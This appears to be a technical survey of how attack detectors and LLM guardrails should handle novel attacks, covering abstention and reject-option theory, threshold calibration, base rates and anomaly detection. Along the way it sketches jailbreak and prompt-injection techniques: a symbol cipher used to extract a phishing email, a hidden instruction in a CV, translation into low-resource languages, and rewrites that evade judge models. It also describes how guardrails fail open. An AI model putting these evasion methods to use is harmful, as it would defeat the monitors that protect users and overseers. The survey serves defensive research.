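# Whether attack detectors and rule generators should abstain or guess on novel attacks

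## Attack detection, rule generation and the choice to abstain

An attack detector is a program that checks inputs to a computer system and judges whether they are hostile. On a network, the input is traffic and the detector is usually an intrusion detection system, which either compares traffic with stored descriptions of known attacks (signature detection) or looks for departures from a model of normal use (anomaly detection). For a large language model, the input is mostly text and the detector is called a guardrail or safety classifier. Eventually, a detector will receive an input that resembles nothing in its rules or training data. It can then guess, by giving a verdict anyway, or abstain, by giving none.

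Two attacks on language models, jailbreaks and prompt injections, come up throughout this subject. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack by the model's own user that aims to get round restrictions on the model's output, such as its refusal to help with a crime. A prompt injection exploits applications that paste untrusted text into the same prompt as their own instructions, so the model may follow the pasted text as if it were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2025) gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it.

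*SoK*, a survey of jailbreak guardrails (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), treats the classifier as a function that takes a prompt, a response or the model's internal features and returns either "allow" or "block". If it returns "block", the system replaces the model's answer with a refusal. A jailbreak therefore succeeds only if the guardrail fails by returning "allow" and the model fails by producing the harmful answer. We cannot assume these failures are independent, since NIST warns that detectors of this sort may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor.

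A rule generator takes an attack that someone has already observed and returns a rule that a detector can use to check later inputs. People have long written such rules by hand, which leaves a gap between the first sighting of an attack and the first defence against it. Yamamoto and Katsurai (2026), in *Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules*, try to close that gap for internet-connected devices. Their system takes one hostile web request and returns either a rule for Suricata, an intrusion detection engine, or nothing. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, do something similar for AI agents (language models that call tools and act on the results). Their generator turns records of successful attacks into new policy text for the agent and into patterns that block particular tool calls.

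### One request through both systems

Suppose a user wants a language model to write an email that tricks a company's staff into giving up their passwords. The model refuses the plain request, so the user invents a cipher that swaps each letter for a symbol, puts the key at the top of the message, and asks the model to decode the rest and reply in the same cipher. Wang and colleagues list encoding and encryption among the known disguises for harmful requests, but this particular cipher isn't in any model's training data.

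A classifier with only two outputs has to guess on a novel attack. It might compute a probability of 0.03 from the symbols that the message is an attack, compare this with a threshold of 0.5 and return "allow". The 0.03 is little evidence that the message is harmless, because nothing in training linked strings like these to either verdict. Blocking the message would have been correct, but the classifier had no better basis for that answer.

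A detector that can abstain needs a third output besides "attack" and "not an attack". *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes such a model as a predictor h, which gives the verdict, and a rejector r, which estimates whether to trust it. For an input x, the combined model returns h(x) when r(x) is above zero and a rejection symbol otherwise. The paper separates two reasons for rejecting an input. Ambiguity rejection covers inputs where the model cannot recover the right answer, such as when the classes overlap. A question about picking locks, for example, might come from a hobbyist or a burglar. Novelty rejection covers inputs too different from anything in the training data.

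Handling the cipher correctly requires novelty rejection, which a rejector can easily fail to provide. A simple and common design, which appears in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), rejects an input when the classifier's highest class probability falls below a set threshold. Here the probability of "ordinary" is 0.97, so the rejector accepts the verdict, and the classifier guesses on exactly the kind of input for which it was given the option to abstain. A separate rejector that measured only the distance between the message and the training data might have caught it. However, Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a rejector with no access to the predictor cannot learn from the predictor's mistakes, which is why designers typically use separate rejectors only for novelty.

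Now suppose the model answered the request, and a week later someone reading the logs notices. The generator receives the message as an attack and has to produce a rule. A rule that matches the exact string of symbols would catch this message again and almost nothing else. David C warns against filters of this kind because attackers have endless ways to rephrase. A rule that matches any message full of unusual symbols would catch the next cipher, but also a good deal of mathematics and emoji. A better rule describes the method, matching any message that contains both a decoding key and a request to answer the decoded text. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) aims for rules of this kind, which describe how a request is disguised and leave out its harmful topic, so that one rule covers other requests disguised the same way.

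Issuing any of these rules untested is a guess. Testing helps only somewhat. The basic checks in *GenTI* (2026), a benchmark for generated intrusion rules, are that a rule fires on all known samples of the attack and does not fire on clean traffic. The exact-string rule passes both checks even though it is nearly useless.

For a generator, abstaining means returning no rule. Yamamoto and Katsurai call this "explicit non-generation" and prefer it to deploying an unverified rule, which could miss attacks or fire on harmless traffic. In their prompt for the component that writes blocking patterns, Ruan and colleagues state that an empty list is correct when the failures it is given do not justify a new rule. The prompt in *GRIDAI* (2025), another generator of Suricata rules, instead instructs the model to generate again if a rule has a format error or does not fire on the attack sample. A generator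 can retry without guessing, as Yamamoto and Katsurai's does, but to abstain it must be allowed to return no rule when the retries run out.

Classifiers and rule generators both face the choice to abstain, but they lack different information. When a classifier abstains, it is still unclear whether the input is an attack. A generator usually starts with a known attack and lacks a description that covers similar attacks without matching ordinary inputs. A wrong verdict affects one input, whereas a wrong rule affects every later input that matches it until someone withdraws the rule. However, a generator can work offline for hours, while a classifier has to return something within the time a user will wait.

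### The default action

When a detector abstains on the ciphered message, the surrounding system still has to let the message through, block it, or refer it to a person or to a stronger, slower detector. The people who deploy the detector may choose this default action without consulting the people who trained it. If the default is to let the message through, abstaining has the same immediate result as the wrong guess did, because the model still receives the attack. The abstention may, however, leave a useful log entry.

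Real systems can have several defaults at once. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAITLYN*, describe a defence against prompt injection that runs scripted rules over any text entering an agent and, if no rule fires, passes the text to a language model for a closer look. Each script returns "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious" with a confidence score, and only "malicious" at or above a threshold counts as firing. So a "suspicious" verdict sends the text on to the language model, just as "benign" does. That amounts to referral. A script that crashes, times out or returns garbled output also counts as not having fired, so that a broken rule cannot hold up ordinary traffic. (The paper's word for this is "a miss", but the second stage may still catch the attack.)

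The outer layer of the same defence, by contrast, "fails open". If the whole check fails or times out, the agent receives the text without a verdict. Liang and colleagues chose this to keep the agent responsive, and they also exempt some noisy tool channels from scanning. A timeout is not quite an abstention, since no component has assessed the evidence and found it weak, but the result is the same for an attacker whose text gets through.

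When a rule generator abstains, the detector keeps using its old rules and allows the next message in the cipher, as it did the last, unless a human analyst writes a new rule. Yamamoto and Katsurai therefore count every attack without a rule as a miss when they score their own system.

### Outcomes and rates

An input is either an attack or ordinary, and a detector that can abstain does one of three things with it.

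| | Flagged | Passed | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | Caught | Miss (false negative) | A miss if the default is to allow, caught if it is to block, undecided if it is to refer |
| **Ordinary input** | False alarm (false positive) | Correctly passed | Correctly passed if the default is to allow, a false alarm if it is to block, undecided if it is to refer |

The false negative rate is the share of all attacks that the system as a whole lets through, including those it lets in after abstaining. The false positive rate is the share of all ordinary inputs that the system flags or blocks, including those it blocks after abstaining. Coverage is the share of all inputs on which the detector gives a verdict, which are those in the "flagged" and "passed" columns.

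Suppose a detector receives 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks. It flags 70 of the attacks, passes 10 and abstains on 20. Of the 900 ordinary inputs, it flags 9, passes 846 and abstains on 45. Coverage is 93.5%. If the system allows inputs when the detector abstains, the false negative rate is 30% and the false positive rate is 1%. If it blocks them, the rates are 10% and 6%. The better default depends on how much harm a miss and a false alarm each cause. Leaving abstentions out of the count would give a false negative rate of 12.5% (10 misses in 80 attacks), which doesn't match the rate under either default.

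Designers of abstaining classifiers often choose coverage in advance. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes methods that fix a target coverage and minimise errors on the accepted inputs from methods that fix a tolerable error level and maximise coverage. Neither approach accounts for what happens to the rejected inputs. For an attack detector, most of the misses may be among those inputs, as in the example above with a default of allow.

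Some published guardrail measures do not account for abstention. Wang and colleagues use a "pass guardrail rate", the share of jailbreak attempts that the guardrail classifies as safe, alongside an attack success rate, which counts only attempts that also draw a harmful answer from the model. The pass guardrail rate is clear when the guardrail can only allow or block. It becomes ambiguous when the guardrail can also abstain, because an attack allowed after an abstention gets through without having been classified as safe. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which tests guardrails for agents that act in physical settings, defines a bypass rate that still works with abstention. It is the share of unsafe episodes in which the harmful instruction reached the agent without the guardrail intervening at any point.

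A rule generator's coverage is the share of attacks for which it issues a rule. In Yamamoto and Katsurai's tests, the system issued no rule for 18.5% of attack instances and detected the other 81.5%, so its coverage equaled its detection rate. They measured detection on the same attacks the system had used to generate the rules, so the 81.5% shows how often generation succeeds but not how well the rules would detect variants of those attacks.

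### Novelty of form and novelty of content

The ciphered request disguises a familiar kind of harm in unfamiliar text. Other requests ask in plain words for help with a kind of harm that the training data never covered. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which describes a guardrail that the company Sangfor runs in production, names these two as the threats that most often get past it. Its example of the second is requests for help in facilitating gambling, which the guardrail had been letting through. Such requests are phrased in an ordinary way, so filters that look for strange text miss them, even though their meaning is far from the training data.

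Arora, Huang and He (2021) draw a similar distinction for text classification in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. They separate background features, such as genre or style, from semantic features, which bear on the label. A classifier trained on film reviews and then given book reviews faces a background shift, because "book" replaces "movie" but the words of praise stay much the same. A flight-booking assistant asked for meal vouchers faces a semantic shift, because its training included no such class of request. In their experiments, methods that estimate the text's probability did better on background shifts, and methods that use the classifier's confidence did better on semantic shifts. A detector that abstains reliably on unfamiliar ciphers may therefore still guess on new kinds of harm described in plain English.

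The parallel with attacks is loose in one respect, because Arora, Huang and He assume that background features are independent of the label, and a disguise is not. Few people with an innocent question would write it in a cipher. An unusual form can therefore be some evidence of hostility, but how much depends on the form. Wang and colleagues cite findings that models have weaker safeguards in languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and attackers exploit this by translating their requests. A message in Zulu may be as unfamiliar to a classifier as the cipher is, but it is weaker evidence of hostility, because most people who write in Zulu do so because they speak it.

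Whether an attack is novel also depends on the defence. Liang and colleagues call an attack "emerging" if it is absent from the defence's initial collection of attacks, was not used to write or check its rules, and matches none of its signatures. By this definition, an encoding that security researchers have known for decades can be novel to a new detector, and it stops being novel once a generator has produced a working rule for it.

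An unfamiliar input is not necessarily harmful. NIST defines out-of-distribution data as data collected at a different time, and possibly under different conditions, from the training data, and its definition does not mention an adversary. Hendrickx and colleagues give four reasons why an input may differ from the training data, only one of which is an attack: the training set was incomplete, someone built the input to mislead, the input is an outlier (from a broken sensor, for example), or the world has changed. Unfamiliarity is therefore a fair reason to abstain but, on its own, a poor reason to flag an input. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes a procedure that assesses unfamiliarity and harm separately. An automatic score picks out conversations that are far in meaning from known ones, and a defensive team then judges whether each cluster of them is a new category of harm, a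 harmless change in what users ask about, or noise.

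## When abstaining costs less than guessing

Unfamiliarity may be a fair reason to abstain, but a person or a slower detector must then deal with the input. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives a rule for when a pattern recogniser should abstain despite this extra work. Attack detection needs a version that weights the two kinds of error differently, because letting an attack through and blocking an honest user rarely do the same amount of harm.

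### Chow's rule for attacks

Suppose an input has probability p of being an attack. Let M be the cost of a miss, F the cost of a false alarm and R the cost of a referral, and assume for now that a referral always ends in the right verdict. Then:

- allowing the input costs pM on average, because it is a mistake only if the input is an attack;
- blocking it costs (1 − p)F, because it is a mistake only if the input is ordinary;
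- referring it costs R either way.

Referring costs less than allowing when R < pM, that is, when p > R/M. It costs less than blocking when R < (1 − p)F, that is, when p < 1 − R/F. Referring therefore costs the least when p is between R/M and 1 − R/F. This range exists only if R/M < 1 − R/F, which rearranges to R < MF/(M + F).

That limit is the most that the better guess can cost. A detector that cannot refer should switch from allowing to blocking at p = F/(M + F), where both guesses cost MF/(M + F). A referral that costs more than this is never worthwhile.

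If M = 100, F = 5 and R = 1, then R is below its limit of about 4.76, and referral has the lowest expected loss when p is between 0.01 and 0.8.

| p | Allow | Block | Refer | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 4.98 | 1 | Allow |
| 0.03 | 3 | 4.85 | 1 | Refer |
| 0.3 | 30 | 3.5 | 1 | Refer |
| 0.9 | 90 | 0.5 | 1 | Block |

The second row is the ciphered message from earlier, which the classifier scored at 0.03 and allowed because its threshold was 0.5. A single threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful. With the penalties used here, the detector should have referred the message despite its low score. It would also have to refer every ordinary input that scores between 0.01 and 0.8, which may be more than the reviewers can handle.

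Papers usually assume that both kinds of error have the same cost. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets the cost of either error to 1 and the cost of rejection to c, so the rule is to reject when p lies between c and 1 − c.

The penalties are a judgement about the deployment. Raising the penalty for a miss from 100 to 1,000 reduces the lower limit from 0.01 to 0.001. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open-weights safety classifier, returns scores to the application, which makes this judgement by applying its own thresholds.

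The reviewer's accuracy also matters. If the reviewer misses one attack in ten, a referral costs 1 + 10p on average, and it costs less than blocking only when p is below 0.27, down from 0.8. The lower limit hardly changes. An imperfect reviewer is therefore still useful for inputs that are probably harmless, but the detector should block many of the suspicious ones itself.

Some work on anomaly detection puts a much stricter limit on R. *How to Allocate your Label Budget?* (2023) requires that R be no larger than either γM or (1 − γ)F, where γ is the share of anomalies among all inputs. It argues that if R were larger, calling everything normal or everything anomalous would cost less than referring. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Rejection* (2023) imposes the same condition. If one input in a thousand is an attack, the condition caps R at 0.1, which rules out a referral at a cost of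 1. But the condition compares a referral with a fixed verdict on an average input, which is the right comparison only if the detector can't tell inputs apart. A detector that can tell them apart will refer only the inputs for which p is above 0.01, and for those a referral still costs less than a guess.

### When abstaining means allowing

If the default action is to allow and nobody reviews the abstentions, abstaining costs pM, the same as allowing, so it is never cheaper than both guesses. R no longer matters, and the choice is between allowing at pM and blocking at (1 − p)F. With the costs above, the detector should allow when p is below 0.048 and block when it is above.

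Keeping the option to abstain anyway can do harm. If abstentions are silently allowed, a detector that still abstains between 0.01 and 0.8 lets through inputs that it should block. At p = 0.3, allowing has an expected loss of 30 and blocking has one of 3.5, so this detector does worse than one that has to guess and uses the right threshold. If abstentions are silently blocked instead, the detector blocks inputs that it should allow. At p = 0.02, blocking has an expected loss of 4.9 and allowing has one of 2. The log entry that an abstention leaves may have some value, but a system can also log the inputs that it allows on purpose.

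### Selective classification

Often nobody can put numbers on M, F and R. Selective classification avoids the problem by measuring how many errors a classifier makes at each level of abstention and leaving the choice of level to the user. In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) call the rejector a selection function, g, which usually accepts an input if a confidence score is above a threshold. Selective risk is the error rate among the inputs that g accepts, and coverage is the share of inputs it accepts. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is good, also lowers selective risk.

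Selective risk is a misleading measure for an attack detector. In the earlier example of 1,000 inputs, the detector gave 935 verdicts and got 19 of them wrong, so its selective risk was only 2%, even though 30% of the attacks got through when the default for abstentions was to allow the input. Selective risk also counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

Heng and Soh use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best way to choose between two hypotheses, to determine which inputs g should reject. Here the hypotheses are that the classifier is right about x and that it is wrong. Let p_c(x) be the probability density of x among inputs the classifier gets right, and p_w(x) the density among those it gets wrong. The best score is the ratio p_c(x)/p_w(x), because accepting the inputs with the highest ratios gives the lowest selective risk at any given coverage. Any other score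 that puts inputs in the same order is equally good. The classifier's highest class probability is one such score if it is calibrated, meaning that verdicts with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Under that assumption, the result agrees with Chow's rule for equal error costs.

Nobody knows the two densities, so Heng and Soh approximate their ratio. One of their scores compares the distance from x to the nearest training examples that the classifier got right with the distance to the nearest ones it got wrong. On ImageNet and its variants, using a model that matches images with text, this score had an average area under the risk–coverage curve (smaller is better) of 0.059, compared with 0.098 for the ordinary nearest-neighbour score. The gains on text were far smaller. On shifted Amazon reviews, the best combination of scores reached 0.136, compared with 0.139 for the highest class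 probability alone.

This score may also not help much with a novel attack. An input far from all the training examples is about equally far from the right ones and the wrong ones, so it gets a middling score. The theorem still holds for such an input, but the data contain almost no information for estimating the ratio.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, ask why real systems fall short of the ideal. Their benchmark is an oracle that accepts every correct verdict before any wrong one. If a classifier is right 70% of the time, the oracle makes no errors at any coverage up to 70%. They bound the gap between the oracle and a real selective classifier by the sum of five terms:

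- noise, because some inputs are ambiguous even to a perfect classifier;
- approximation error, because the model may be too simple to learn the best rule;
- ranking error, because the confidence score puts some wrong verdicts ahead of right ones;
- statistical error, from evaluating on a finite sample;
- a remainder for imperfect training and for shifts between training data and later inputs.

Recalibrating the scores therefore does little to narrow the gap. If a correction preserves the order of the scores, the system accepts the same inputs at each coverage as before. In tests on a standard set of small images, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling, a common correction that divides the model's raw outputs by a constant, made the probabilities more accurate but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks does change the order, and it shrank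 the gap the most. The gap widened as they corrupted the images more heavily.

Calibration still matters for attack detection. A team that wants to refer its least certain 5% of inputs only has to rank them correctly by certainty, but Chow's rule compares p with fixed thresholds such as 0.01, so the values of p must also be calibrated.

Methods for predicting when a language model guardrail is wrong fall far short of a perfect predictor. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained separate models to predict whether a guardrail's verdict on a given input was correct. They used 13 safety and security datasets and tested on each one after leaving it out of training. The three guardrails had overall error rates of 33–44%, so a perfect predictor could have accepted 56–67% of their verdicts without error. The best real rankings accepted 24–36% at an error rate of 10%. That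 24–36% is somewhat generous, because Faulkner and colleagues read it off labelled test results, whereas an operator would have to choose the threshold beforehand.

### Setting the threshold on held-out data

A designer can choose a threshold beforehand by scoring labelled calibration inputs that were not used in training, then taking the most permissive threshold that keeps the error rate on them within a set limit. Zhou and Wang (2026) tested this method in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*. With 200 simulated calibration inputs and a limit of 5% errors among accepted inputs, the chosen threshold exceeded the limit on fresh data in 49–73% of trials. A designer who tries many thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes will tend to pick one whose error rate on the calibration inputs was low by chance.

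To allow for luck in the calibration data, the designer certifies a threshold only if an upper confidence bound on its error rate is within the error budget, and tightens the bound to account for the number of thresholds tried. If the true error rate equaled the budget, α, the first k accepted inputs would contain no errors with probability (1 − α)^k. To try 200 thresholds with at most a 10% chance of certifying any that exceed the budget, that probability has to be below 0.1/200. Zhou and Wang calculate that this takes 73 error-free inputs for a budget of 10%, and 149 for a budget of 5%. If no threshold passes, the system abstains on everything. In simulated trials where the test data came from the same source as the calibration data, none of the certified thresholds went over budget.

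Conformal risk control is a simpler method with a weaker guarantee. It keeps the error rate within budget on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set may still give a threshold that exceeds the budget. *CORA* (2026) uses it to decide when an agent that operates a phone may act without asking. For each threshold, let k be the number of harmful actions, out of n calibration actions, that would have gone ahead. The method picks the most permissive threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is within the budget. The 1 added to k counts the next, unseen action as harmful. With 999 calibration actions and a budget of 1%, k can be at most 9. Even if k is zero, the budget sets a minimum sample size, which *ConfGuard* (2026), a system that monitors machine-maintenance agents, gives as 19 cases for a 5% budget.

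The effect of a budget depends on what it is a share of. *CORA* limits the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and executed. A detector with a 1% budget defined this way could allow every input and still meet its target if attacks made up 0.5% of inputs. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026), on sorting security alerts by attack technique, likewise bounds the share of all attack alerts that the system sorts wrongly, but it does not guarantee the error rate among the alerts the system chooses to sort. That rate can rise or fall as the threshold moves, and *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) states that the standard method can then fail "arbitrarily badly". The paper extends the method to such cases under an added stability condition.

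An attack detector can avoid both difficulties by calibrating on attacks alone, so that the budget is a miss rate. Ray (2026) did this in *What Can Be Enforced?* with 23 judges (models that score how likely an instruction is to break a policy), using 97 ordinary and 35 malicious instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents. At a 5% budget, the only qualifying threshold for every judge was one that blocked everything. The sample size is enough to explain this, because Ray calibrated on half the data at a time, which leaves 17 or 18 attacks, and a 5% budget needs at least 19. At a 10% budget, the formula allows no misses in a calibration sample this small. One of the better judges, Gemma-2-9B, then missed 1% of attacks and blocked 78% of ordinary instructions.

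Some detectors have no score on which to set a threshold. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, note that many hosted language models don't expose their probabilities, and they certify the guardrail's instructions instead. Their first procedure writes 20 candidate prompts and uses held-out attacks to compute an upper bound on the miss rate of each. Among the prompts whose bound is within a set limit, it keeps the one that allows the most ordinary inputs. If no prompt passes, it returns nothing, which happened in 4 of 12 prompt-injection settings. A second procedure, which rewrites prompts using earlier certification results, found a passing prompt in all 12. Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on the test data. The limits were loose, though, at 10–30% of attacks, and tightening them blocked more ordinary inputs.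 For one judge, lowering the limit from 30% to 10% cut the share of ordinary inputs allowed from 86% to 58%.

### Why the rule is weakest on novel attacks

Chow's rule requires a trustworthy p, but papers disagree about how accurate p must be. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which are impossible to get in practice. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* argues that the classifier only needs to know which side of each limit p falls on. With the costs used above, for example, the detector refers the input whether p is 0.3 or 0.6.

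This helps least at the lower limit, where the detector has to distinguish 0.005 from 0.02 and a novel attack with a wrongly low score gets through. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. But someone has to tune those thresholds on known examples, which don't include the errors the detector makes on a novel attack.

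Guardrails can be accurate and still have badly calibrated probabilities. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested the guardrail WildGuard on prompts produced by various jailbreak methods. WildGuard's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 92.8%, but its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 34.9%. *ProbGuard* (2026), which estimates risk from the probabilities a model gives to its possible next words, reports a much lower calibration error of about 2.5% for one model and dataset. However, this is an average, so it can be low even if the scores for a few novel attacks are far off. Faulkner and colleagues obtained a calibration error of about 21% at best on datasets left out of training, although their rankings remained useful.

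Certified thresholds avoid this problem because they work with any score, however badly calibrated. They do require exchangeability, which means that when all the inputs are ranked by score, the new input is as likely as any calibration input to take any given place. That holds if someone draws all the inputs at random from one pool, but not if someone writes a new attack because the old ones score too high. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) makes the same point about attackers who alter test inputs. Some guarantees don't need exchangeability, but all the ones described so far do.

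Zhou and Wang simulated six groups of inputs, calibrated certified thresholds on three and tested them on the other three. The thresholds went over budget in 9–30% of trials, where the certificate permitted 10%. With all six groups mixed, they had done so in at most 1%. On real data, the rate rose only to 2–6% for a detector of AI-generated images facing three unseen image generators, but it reached 18–26% for detectors of faulty machine sounds with three of the four scoring methods.

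The average hides how much the image results depended on which generators were in the test. With a budget of 20%, the threshold never went over budget when the test included at most one of the three hardest generators, and always did when it included all three. Nobody in this experiment was trying to beat the detector, but an attacker who finds a hard group can use it every time. As a remedy, Zhou and Wang also tried computing a threshold for each calibration group and applying the strictest. In the simulation, this brought the violations back within the permitted rate, but coverage fell from 62% to 2% with a 10% budget.

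An attack that a certificate doesn't cover may still fail. Jawad and colleagues gave an attacker up to 100 tries at each attack and counted a miss if any try got through. The prompt they had certified at 10% missed at most 7% of attacks, while prompts from two ordinary optimisers missed up to 80%. They call this result a diagnostic because the certificate didn't guarantee it.

The detectors did much worse in Ray's experiment with rewritten inputs. Ray had 11 of the judges score the 35 malicious instructions, at a fixed threshold of 0.5, before and after Ray added the same short passage to each instruction. The addition left the instructions just as malicious. For 8 of the 11 judges, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points, or 7 to 21 more misses out of 35. For the other three, the data could not rule out that the miss rate had stayed the same.

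Ray chose the passage in advance rather than searching for the most effective one, so a determined attacker could presumably do more damage. On the other hand, the threshold of 0.5 was arbitrary, and the result doesn't prove that a calibrated one would fail. Ray shows how to repair a certificate in principle, by finding the largest rise in misses that rewriting can cause and subtracting it from the budget before calibrating. This works only if the rise is smaller than the budget, and a rise of 20 points is twice a budget of 10%. The rewritten attacks scored in the same range as ordinary inputs, so lowering the threshold or widening the range for referral enough to catch all of them would also stop nearly everything else.

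## How signature and anomaly detectors treat unfamiliar inputs

Chow's rule starts from the probability that an input is an attack, but many detectors never compute that probability. A signature detector only checks whether an input matches a stored rule, and an anomaly detector only measures how far the input is from ordinary use. Neither can abstain, so each makes a guess fixed by its design. The signature detector treats an unfamiliar input as ordinary, and the anomaly detector treats it as suspect.

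### What each detector stores and compares

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audit their own defence, CASCADE, in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*. CASCADE includes a signature detector for text, which stores 93 regular expressions (search patterns) for content such as attempts to extract a system prompt. The detector undoes common disguises, for example by decoding Base64 and converting Cyrillic look-alikes to Latin letters, and checks every pattern against four versions of the text. It flags the text if the wording suggests an injection or if a risk score exceeds 50 out of 100, and otherwise lets it pass.

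The ciphered message from earlier would probably get through. The engine decodes only standard encodings, so no pattern would match the symbols, and the output would be the same as for a harmless request, such as one for a soup recipe. A signature detector has no model of ordinary text, so it can't distinguish a harmless input from an attack that its rules don't cover.

An anomaly detector stores a model of ordinary inputs and a threshold. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, built two for network flows, which are summaries of a connection's packet counts, sizes and timings. One was an isolation forest, which splits the data at random values of random features and scores a flow as more unusual the fewer splits it takes to separate it from the rest. The other was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs each flow, with larger errors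 for flows unlike the training data. Zaro trained both only on harmless flows and set each threshold so that about 1% of harmless flows would score above it. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) uses the same procedure for language models, fitting an isolation forest to features of harmless prompts, though other scores of unfamiliarity could replace the forest.

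An alarm from an anomaly detector means only that the input is unusual. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) points out that many systems promoted as detecting zero-day attacks, which exploit a previously unknown vulnerability, actually detect unusual behaviour. An attack on a new vulnerability may look ordinary in the features the detector measures, in which case the detector misses it, just as a signature detector would.

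Much recent research instead uses supervised classifiers, which learn from labelled examples of both attacks and ordinary inputs. They label an unfamiliar input according to which side of the learned boundary it falls on, so they don't treat all novel inputs the same way.

### The base-rate calculation

On a network, an alarm usually goes to a person, so flagging everything unusual amounts to referring it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of the alarms are real. If π is the share of inputs that are attacks, d the share of attacks that the detector catches and f its false positive rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

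πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Suppose a detector receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks, and catches 90 of them.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 90 | 90% |

Catching all 100 attacks would raise the share of alarms that are real in the first row only from 0.9% to 1%. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate has to be about as low as πd, which is 0.009% here.

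With the costs used earlier (100 for a miss, 5 for a false alarm and 1 for a referral), referring an input is worthwhile only if it has at least a 1% chance of being an attack. At a false positive rate of 1%, an alarm raises that chance from 0.01% to 0.9%, so ignoring the alarm costs less than reviewing it if the reviewers know nothing else about the input. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, reviewing the alarms is clearly worthwhile.

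*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument for a small computer installation with 1,000,000 log records a day and two attempted intrusions, each affecting ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events. Even a detector that caught both intrusions would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, the security officer would get 100 false alarms a day and only 2% of alarms would be real, "by which time no one will care less when the alarm goes off". The evidence for this last point was indirect, drawn from studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run the experiment in computer security.

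Axelsson then compared the requirement with published test results. The anomaly detectors' false positive rates were at least ten times too high. The best signature detector in a large evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, came close to the requirement. However, the signature detectors' detection rates in that evaluation fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks.

Attacks may make up a larger share of a language model's inputs. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) assumes that 1% of the tool outputs an agent reads carry an attack. At that rate, if a detector caught 90% of attacks with a 1% false positive rate, 48% of its alarms would be real. But *BrowseSafe++* (2026), which tests how well models detect injections in web pages, found that the lowest false positive rate among frontier models was 3.8–4.8%, for Claude Opus 5.5. Even if a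 detector with a 3.8% false positive rate caught every attack, only about 21% of its alarms would be real if 1 in 100 inputs were an attack, and about 0.3% if 100 in a million were.

### Why anomaly detection struggled outside the laboratory

*Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) asked why so few working networks used anomaly detection, despite years of research and machine learning's success in areas such as spam filtering. Its main answer was that machine learning is good at recognising things similar to its training examples. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector learns only from examples of ordinary traffic, so its designer has to assume that they cover all ordinary behaviour and that anything else is hostile. This assumption constantly fails because real traffic varies so much that odd but harmless events are common.

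They also argued that errors do more harm in attack detection than in other applications. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses little, whereas a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack may compromise the whole network. Even a correct alarm leaves what they called a semantic gap, since the analyst learns that some traffic is unusual but not what it means or what to do about it. Realistic traffic with reliable labels is also hard to obtain, partly for privacy reasons, so good laboratory results may not hold on a working network.

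### Measurements on held-out attacks

Zaro's experiment tests several of these claims. It used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a standard set of network traffic with six usable attack families. For each family, Zaro retrained four supervised classifiers without that family and measured how much of it they caught at a false positive rate of about 1%. The two anomaly detectors had trained on no attacks, so every family was new to them. Zaro also altered known attacks to evade the supervised classifiers, with changes that at most roughly doubled a typical feature.

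| Detector | Altered known attacks caught (worst case) | Held-out families caught (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% |
| Isolation forest | not in this comparison | 10.5% |
| Autoencoder | not in this comparison | 4.6% |

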